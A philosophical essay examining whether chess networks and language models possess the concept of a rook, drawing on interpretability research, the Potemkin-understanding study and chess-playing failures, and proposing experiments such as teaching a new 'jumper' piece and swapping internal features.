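Wu uses a similar example to separate learning from a description and learning from examples. One system can follow any rule written out for it, but has no procedure for working out which rule fits a set of examples. It can therefore learn something new only after someone else has found the rule.

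Wu argues that an invented system that can't learn is enough to refute the claim that perfect application *guarantees* an ability to learn, though inventing one would be a bad way to argue about a real network. We may still have other grounds for thinking that a real network can learn, such as knowledge of how it works.

The evidence best supports the second row for Mészáros's network. The network also acquired the rook's moves from examples, but it did so together with a training procedure that adjusted its weights. Now that training is over, it may not be able to learn anything new by itself.

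Wu doesn't claim that a system must be able to learn new concepts in order to have one, and this seems right. A chess player who could no longer form new memories after a brain injury would still have the concept of a rook.

### Teaching a network a new piece

Wu's distinctions suggest an experiment with chess networks that Wu doesn't carry out. Suppose a new piece, the jumper, moves any distance along a file or rank like a rook but can jump over anything in its way. A person who knows what a rook is could learn how the jumper moves from one sentence.

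To teach it by example, researchers could retrain a network like the one that Mészáros and colleagues built:

1. Give the jumper its own letter, J, in the input. The outputs can stay the same, because they already include every move along a file or rank.
2. Train the network on positions where the jumper moves, but use only 32 of the 64 squares as its starting points.
3. Test it on the other 32 squares, with pieces in the jumper's way.
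4. Repeat the experiment with an untrained network and compare how many examples each one needs.

If the network treated J as another R, it would not jump. If it learned a separate rule for each pair of squares, it would fail on the 32 new starting squares. If it needed far fewer examples than the untrained network and succeeded on the new squares, it would probably be reusing what it had learned about straight lines. It could have learned that from queens as well as rooks, so researchers would need to check whether altering its internal state for a rook affected how it moved the jumper.

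The number of examples matters because networks can learn a lot with enough retraining. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) taught small language models to make legal chess moves using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples, and found that they made fewer mistakes with more examples. If a network needed as many examples to learn the jumper as it had needed for the rook, its knowledge of the rook would not be helping much.

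Teaching the jumper by rule is harder, because Mészáros's network takes only chess positions as input. Researchers would have to train a new network that also receives a short description of each piece. The description could state whether the piece moves in straight lines, diagonally or both, how far it can go, from one to seven squares, and whether it can jump. This gives 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 descriptions, but only 39 different pieces, because jumping makes no difference to a piece that moves only one square. The rook, bishop and queen are among them, and so is the king if we ignore check and castling.

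The researchers would leave the jumper out of training and then give the network its description without changing any weights. In a separate trial, they would replace the description with two examples. One would show the jumper moving legally from a1 to a8 over a piece on a4, and the other would show that its move from a1 to an empty b2 is illegal. Only one of the 39 pieces fits both examples, so they would be enough to identify it. If the network succeeded with the description but failed with the examples, it would be like Wu's system that can follow a rule but can't find one. For the test to be fair, the training would have to include other pieces taught by example.

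Researchers could test retention by removing the description or examples and starting another game. The network would have no record of the jumper, because its weights hadn't changed. A retrained network would store what it had learned in its weights, but it might have become worse at moving ordinary rooks, so researchers would have to test that again.

Failing to learn the jumper wouldn't show that a network lacked the concept of a rook, any more than it would for the player with the brain injury. Success would be more informative, especially on new squares and after only a few examples. It would suggest that the network could separate two parts of the rook's rule, keeping the straight lines and dropping the ban on jumping. A person who learned the jumper could also explain how it differs from a rook, but a network that outputs only moves couldn't.

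## Whether language models have the ordinary concept of a rook

A general-purpose language model can explain how a rook differs from a piece that jumps. It can also write that many people call the rook a castle, that a carver might make one from boxwood, that rooks decide many endgames, and that no rook can jump over a pawn. The engine's internal board could not express the claim about jumping, or any claim about wood. So the language model seems to have much of what the engine lacked.

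Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) said that playing chess against a language model seems daft, because the model has at most read some texts about chess and has no concept of a rook or a knight. The same article reported that one model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, did surprisingly well against the weaker settings of Stockfish. Nearly everything that makes a piece a rook can be stated in a few sentences, so reading is a better way to learn what a rook is than what a dog is.

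### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding something as seeing how its parts or aspects connect, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it connects many presentations of a thing to one internal state. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects such states into facts, which it may update as the world changes. It has principled understanding when it finds a rule that underlies many facts. For a rook, these tiers might be recognising one under any description, knowing that a particular rook is now on d8, and having a general procedure for how rooks move.

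Their main example of the first tier comes from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers there looked for features, which are directions in the space of a network's activations that seem to stand for something. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time.

One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was the bridge's name, the phrase "the colored bridge in SF", a description in another language or a picture. To test whether the feature was instead for bridges in general or for famous landmarks, the researchers checked that it responded most strongly only when the input concerned this bridge. They then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude would ordinarily have replied that it was an artificial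 intelligence and had none, but it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and its cables.

The last test, steering, shows that the feature helps cause what the model says. Beckmann and Queloz also see the result as a case of misapplication, which matters because a concept must allow for mistakes. But the researchers caused this mistake from outside, much as pressing on your eyelid can make you see light. A mistake the model made by itself, such as taking another orange bridge for this one, would be better evidence that the feature represents something and can misrepresent it.

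Addition on a circle of 113 numbers provides their example of the third tier. When a sum goes past 112, the count starts again from 0, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. A small network trained on such sums by Neel Nanda and colleagues first memorised its examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. It had learned to treat numbers as angles. To add *a* and *b*, it in effect gave each possible answer *c* a score made up of terms like this one:

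cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Here *k* is a frequency. The trigonometric calculation that replaced the network's memorised sums combined five frequencies. The right answer, 13, gets the maximum score of 1 at every frequency. The wrong answer 14 scores 0.998 at *k* = 1, but would score −0.94 at a frequency of 50. Other wrong answers do well at that frequency but badly at others, so only 13 scores well at all of them.

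The general method replaced the memorised answers gradually, so for a while the network contained both. Beckmann and Queloz think large language models permanently combine sophisticated mechanisms with shallow ones. Even Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because a shortcut was good enough by then.

### What a rook feature would have to do

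If a large language model has a rook feature, that feature should respond to "rook", to the printed symbol for the piece, to "castle" in a beginner's question, to *tour* in a French chess column and to the Russian name *ladya*, which means "boat". It should also respond when the text implies a rook without naming it, as in "White is the exchange up", which means that White has won a rook for a bishop or a knight. A chess player who reads that phrase thinks of rooks at once.

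The feature should not activate for Windsor Castle, the Eiffel Tower or the black bird also called a rook. This is feasible because a model can use the surrounding words to distinguish a word's senses. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, "water" and "mud" show that a "bank" is the side of a river. The feature should also distinguish rooks from other pieces, because a general feature for chess would pass most of the tests so far.

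I think swapping such a feature for another would be more useful than steering it. Steering might make the model bring every conversation round to rooks, or say that it is a rook, but this would mainly show that the feature affects what the model talks about. For a swap, researchers could describe a board with only a white bishop on d4 (leaving out the kings for simplicity), replace the bishop feature with the rook feature inside the model, and ask how many squares the piece can reach, what it is worth, and what a French player would call it. The answers should change from 13 squares on the diagonals to 14 on the file and rank, from about three pawns to about five, and from *fou* to *tour*. If one swap changed all these answers, the model would be using a single state for description, calculation and translation. That would be close to what philosophers mean when they require a concept to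 be usable in many different thoughts.

The swap might also change the French name and the value but leave the piece moving diagonally. The model would then have one state for talking about rooks and another, poorly connected to it, for moving them.

This kind of split is harder to see with the Golden Gate Bridge, because no rule makes something the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz place a feature's defining connections, such as "cat" to "mammal", in the first tier and general procedures in the third. But the rook's defining connections are largely a procedure. A feature that led only to the words "moves in straight lines" would belong to the first tier, and the model might still be unable to identify the squares on those lines.

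Failing to find a single rook feature would also be weak evidence that a language model lacks the concept. Sparse autoencoders sometimes split one feature into several, such as one for rooks in endings and another for rooks in openings, and researchers still disagree about whether the features these autoencoders find are ones the model itself uses.

### Learning about rooks from text

The best-known argument that meaning can't be learned from text comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), in which the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is very good at spotting patterns taps the cable and, after a while, cuts it and answers in place of one of them. It can handle small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks,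 the octopus can't help because it has never encountered sticks or bears.

If the islanders had been playing chess through the cable, the octopus could have taken over the game. The messages are the moves, so the octopus would have dealt with everything a player at the other end deals with. The thought experiment shows that a text-only learner may miss a lot about sticks, but such a learner would miss far less about rooks.

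Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) reply to arguments of this sort in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They hold that meaning comes from conceptual role, so you can't tell whether a model has meanings from its training data or the task it learned, and have to examine how its internal states are related. They conclude that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. A rook is largely defined by its role, so this view suits the concept of a rook better than it suits almost any other. But it leaves open which of the model's roles counts if what the model writes about rooks doesn't match what it does with them.

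Goldstein and Levinstein review some evidence about how much of such a role text can supply. In one experiment, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 small text grids filled with 0s except for a single 1, and asked for the direction of the 1. After examples that used only north and east, the model could also label south and west. It had evidently learned from text how the directions are related, and a rook's move involves little more than a direction and a clear path.

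In another experiment, Sam Musker and Pavlick described an object to GPT-4, varying its structure, its original purpose and how someone used it, and asked whether it was a mop. The model's judgements resembled people's. Compromising any of these factors counted against the object being a mop, and structure and use mattered more than original purpose. The same method would work for the concept of a rook. A story could say that a toymaker carved a tower as a rook, but that two players have agreed to use it as their missing bishop. Someone with the ordinary concept will say that it is a bishop for this game, despite its shape and the toymaker's intention. Musker and Pavlick were reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 had a causal model of mops, because they had only its answers as evidence.

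Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models have representations, but much less sure that they have beliefs and desires. To have these, a model also needs stable dispositions to act, such that its outputs are best explained as steps towards a goal. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive. A model that says rooks can't jump and then moves a rook over another piece has at best an unstable disposition.

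Patrick Butlin argues in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021) that a pure language model can't understand human language, because it performs only linguistic tasks and so doesn't represent the objects that language describes. A chatbot may be able to have our concepts if some of its tasks concern the world outside language. It wouldn't need to perceive anything, since people routinely share concepts through language. For example, the beginner who thinks that rooks move diagonally can think about rooks partly because she belongs to a community of people who know what rooks are. A chatbot that someone is using to play a real game seems to meet Butlin's condition.

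Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen set a less demanding condition for a weaker claim. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), they argue that a model's words may refer to things because of the history of the text it learned from. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail isn't a picture of Churchill, because nothing connects the ant with him. When a model writes "rook", by contrast, a chain of uses leads back through its training text to people who were playing with rooks.

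A sceptic can reply that the chain needs more than copying. In Saul Kripke's version of the theory, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for, and it isn't obvious that a model intends anything. Butlin's route has a similar weakness. The beginner belongs to the community partly because she takes correction from the right sources, such as the rulebook, her teacher, and her opponent when he is right. We could test a chatbot by confidently telling it, wrongly, that rooks move diagonally. If it accepted every correction, it would be deferring to whoever was typing rather than to chess players.

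Even if the chain holds, someone can refer to rooks while knowing almost nothing about them. A person who has only overheard the word "rook" at a party can ask what a rook is, and her question is about rooks. The chain would give the language model about as much as she has, so the case for its having the concept would have to rest mostly on its internal states.

Other sceptics suspect that researchers find what they expect to find. According to IBM's *A Microsoft researcher sent some goats on a mission* (2026), Adrian de Wynter examined hundreds of computer science papers and found that 57% assumed from the start that language models had human-like traits. Of the papers that set out to study such traits, 77% concluded that the models had them. De Wynter then built a neural network out of goats in the video game Age of Empires II. A goat on grass is a 0, a goat on a bridge is a 1, and together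 the goats can carry out the same basic operations as a computer. When he described the goats in the language that people use for AI, they sounded cooperative and purposeful.

The percentages are a good reason to distrust a study that starts from claims about what a model "knows". The goat example proves less, because even though a few logic gates have no concept of anything, it doesn't follow that an enormous herd organised like a large language model would have none. A functionalist would accept that it might have concepts, and someone who finds this absurd is relying on the same intuition as Searle's Chinese Room. The swap experiment, at least, doesn't depend on the assumption that the model has human traits, since its result could come out either way.

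### Stating the rule and obeying it

ChatGPT could recite the rules of chess from the start, but early versions often broke them. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a forum post, argued that it still understood them fully. In the post's main example, ChatGPT gave checkmate on its 19th move with a queen on e8, and it added the symbol for checkmate to the move. The checkmate depended on at least six of its pieces. One game is weak evidence, though it would be surprising if ChatGPT had found that move by luck.

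In *Could illegal moves be explicitly prohibited in the prompt*, people mostly blamed ChatGPT's illegal moves on its memory for the position. It had only the list of moves, so it was in effect playing blindfold. Many people who know how a rook moves would soon lose track of one under those conditions. As with the networks trained only on move records, an illegal rook move may just mean that the model has the rook on the wrong square. Giving it the full position before every move would rule out that explanation.

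In June 2025 ChatGPT lost badly to a chess program for the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s. The man who ran the match reported that ChatGPT also confused rooks with bishops. One commenter on Slashdot's *ChatGPT Just Got 'Absolutely Wrecked' at Chess* compared it to a person who knows the rules but has no real experience of the game. Inexperience would explain the heavy defeat, but it doesn't by itself explain confusing the two pieces.

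In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu, Linlu Qiu and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They told several models that the knights and bishops had swapped places at the start of the game, and asked whether short openings were legal. White's knights now start on c1 and f1, so the familiar knight move to f3 becomes illegal, while a strange-looking move to g3 becomes legal. The models could identify where the pieces now stood but judged the openings much less accurately than in ordinary chess. They seem to have relied heavily on openings in their training data. The rooks stay in their corners in this version and rarely move so early, so the result concerns chess knowledge in general more than the rook.

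The result with the swapped openings dates from 2023. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so nobody should assume that a current one will fail just because the bishops start on different squares. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish crystallised understanding, which a model acquires in training and then keeps, from fluid understanding, the ability to find a new principle when it meets a new problem. The main test of fluid understanding is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a model has to discover a rule that it didn't learn in training. The swapped openings demand less than that, because the researchers told the models what had changed.

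How well a model plays can also depend on the software around it, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness writes the prompts, keeps records and lets the model use other programs. A chess harness could reject every illegal move and ask for another, or pass the position to a conventional engine. Like AlphaZero, the whole system could then never play an illegal move, but we could learn little from its record about whether the language model itself had connected the rule it states with the moves it makes.

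In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues studied the gap between stating a definition and using the concept. They argue that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. If someone correctly says that a rook moves any distance along a file or rank but can't jump over other pieces, we expect them to pick out its legal moves. A model might misunderstand in ways no person does, and then the same answers would be much weaker evidence that it understands.

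Researchers tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to use the concepts they had defined correctly. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing, the average error score for recognising examples was 0.55. Since a guess is right half the time, the models were wrong in a little over a quarter of cases. The average scores for producing examples and for editing them were both 0.40. In one case GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't rhyme.

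These models are old, so the rates may well be lower for 2026 models. But the argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates. A model's perfect description of a rook is still weaker evidence than the same description from a person, until we know whether the model's mistakes are like a person's.

People also have gaps between what they can state and what they can do, sometimes in the other direction. In a match against Anatoly Karpov in 1974, Viktor Korchnoi, one of the strongest players in the world, asked the arbiter whether he was allowed to castle while his rook was under attack, which the rules permit. He had been moving rooks superbly for decades without being sure of this. Nobody would say that he lacked the concept, partly because he could act on the answer once he heard it.

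### Pieces that look like Stormtroopers

In *Elephants Still Don't Play Chess* (2026), published in their newsletter What to Tell the Robot, the roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins describe a different sort of failure. They report that ChatGPT can now read the position accurately from pictures of very different ordinary chess sets. But when given a photograph of a vintage Star Wars set, in which Yoda is the white king and Emperor Palpatine the black one, ChatGPT 5.2 couldn't reliably work out the position and asked which figure was which.

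Tellex and her nephew couldn't tell either. They wondered whether Chewbacca was a bishop or a knight, and whether the Stormtrooper was a pawn or a rook. So they picked up the figures and looked underneath, where the makers had printed a small chess symbol. Chewbacca was a knight and the Stormtrooper a pawn. According to the paper, ChatGPT could ask someone to turn a piece over but couldn't do it itself, and acting to gather information is a part of intelligence that language models still lack.

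This may be right about intelligence, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT lacks the concept of a rook. Somebody watching the game through a window couldn't turn the pieces over either, and could still have the concept. If anything, ChatGPT's question suggests that it has the concept. Someone who knows that a rook can look like anything has to find out which figures are being used as rooks, whereas a program that identified rooks only by their resemblance to towers would have no reason to ask.

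As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts* notes, people sort things by what they know about how the things work as well as by appearance. Someone who knows chess can identify a rook in a Star Wars set this way without touching it. In a photograph of the starting position, the figures in the corners are the rooks, and the eight identical ones in front are the pawns. In a series of photographs from later in the game, a figure that has crossed the board along a row or column in one move can't be a pawn, a knight or a bishop. Researchers could give a model photographs like these. If it recognised rooks in ordinary sets but could not use their places or moves to identify them here, its ability to recognise rooks would depend on their appearance. Tellex's picture came from the middle of a game, so it gave ChatGPT much less information about which pieces were rooks.

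### Failures unlike a person's

*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a talk abstract posted in January 2026, suggests studying language models with methods developed for animals, infants and patients with brain injuries. It claims that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. It adds that these patterns may draw attention to parts of human cognition that earlier research mostly overlooked but that are essential to what we mean by "concept".

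A model that explained a rhyme and then failed to produce one would show this pattern. Goldstein and Levinstein mention another example, the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to answer questions that depend on B being A. A person who learns that the castle is the rook doesn't need to learn separately that the rook is the castle.

The comparison with patients is limited because a language model has no earlier period of normal play. If a chess player can still explain the rook's move after a stroke but keeps getting it wrong on the board, her doctors will probably conclude that she has the concept and has lost part of her access to it. Her normal play before the stroke supports that conclusion. A language model that shows the same pattern might have poor access to a good representation, or it might never have had one.

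An unusual pattern could also mean that the model has a different concept. For instance, it might treat the rook as a piece that can't move diagonally but can jump over other pieces. Its mistakes would then be consistent. It would jump rooks over pawns in every kind of position, accept such moves from its opponent, and describe them as legal when asked. We could work out what its concept was from these mistakes, as we can with the beginner.

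The mistakes that Mancoridis and colleagues found look less orderly. The researchers also had models judge examples the models had just produced, and their answers were sometimes inconsistent. A model that writes that rooks can't jump, makes one jump, and then labels the move illegal seems to have at least two mechanisms that give different answers, rather than a consistent concept of some other piece.

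Beckmann and Queloz's picture would lead us to expect this. The model may have both a good representation of the rook and a collection of habits picked up from game records, and either may produce the next move. The model could still have the ordinary concept, since a person playing quickly also moves by habit and sometimes breaks a rule she could have stated. But when she notices, she goes by the rule and doesn't wonder whether rooks can jump after all.

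It matters which mechanism controls a model's play when the model can check its moves. Researchers could give it the full position, collect its illegal rook moves, and ask it to examine each one before playing on. They would need to mix in legal moves so that it couldn't pass by withdrawing every move. If it withdrew the illegal moves and kept the legal ones, even on strange boards and when someone insisted that it was wrong, its statement of the rule would be controlling its play. A model that passed, and whose answers all changed together when researchers swapped a bishop feature for a rook feature, would have most of what people have when they have the concept, even if it still made mistakes that no person would make.
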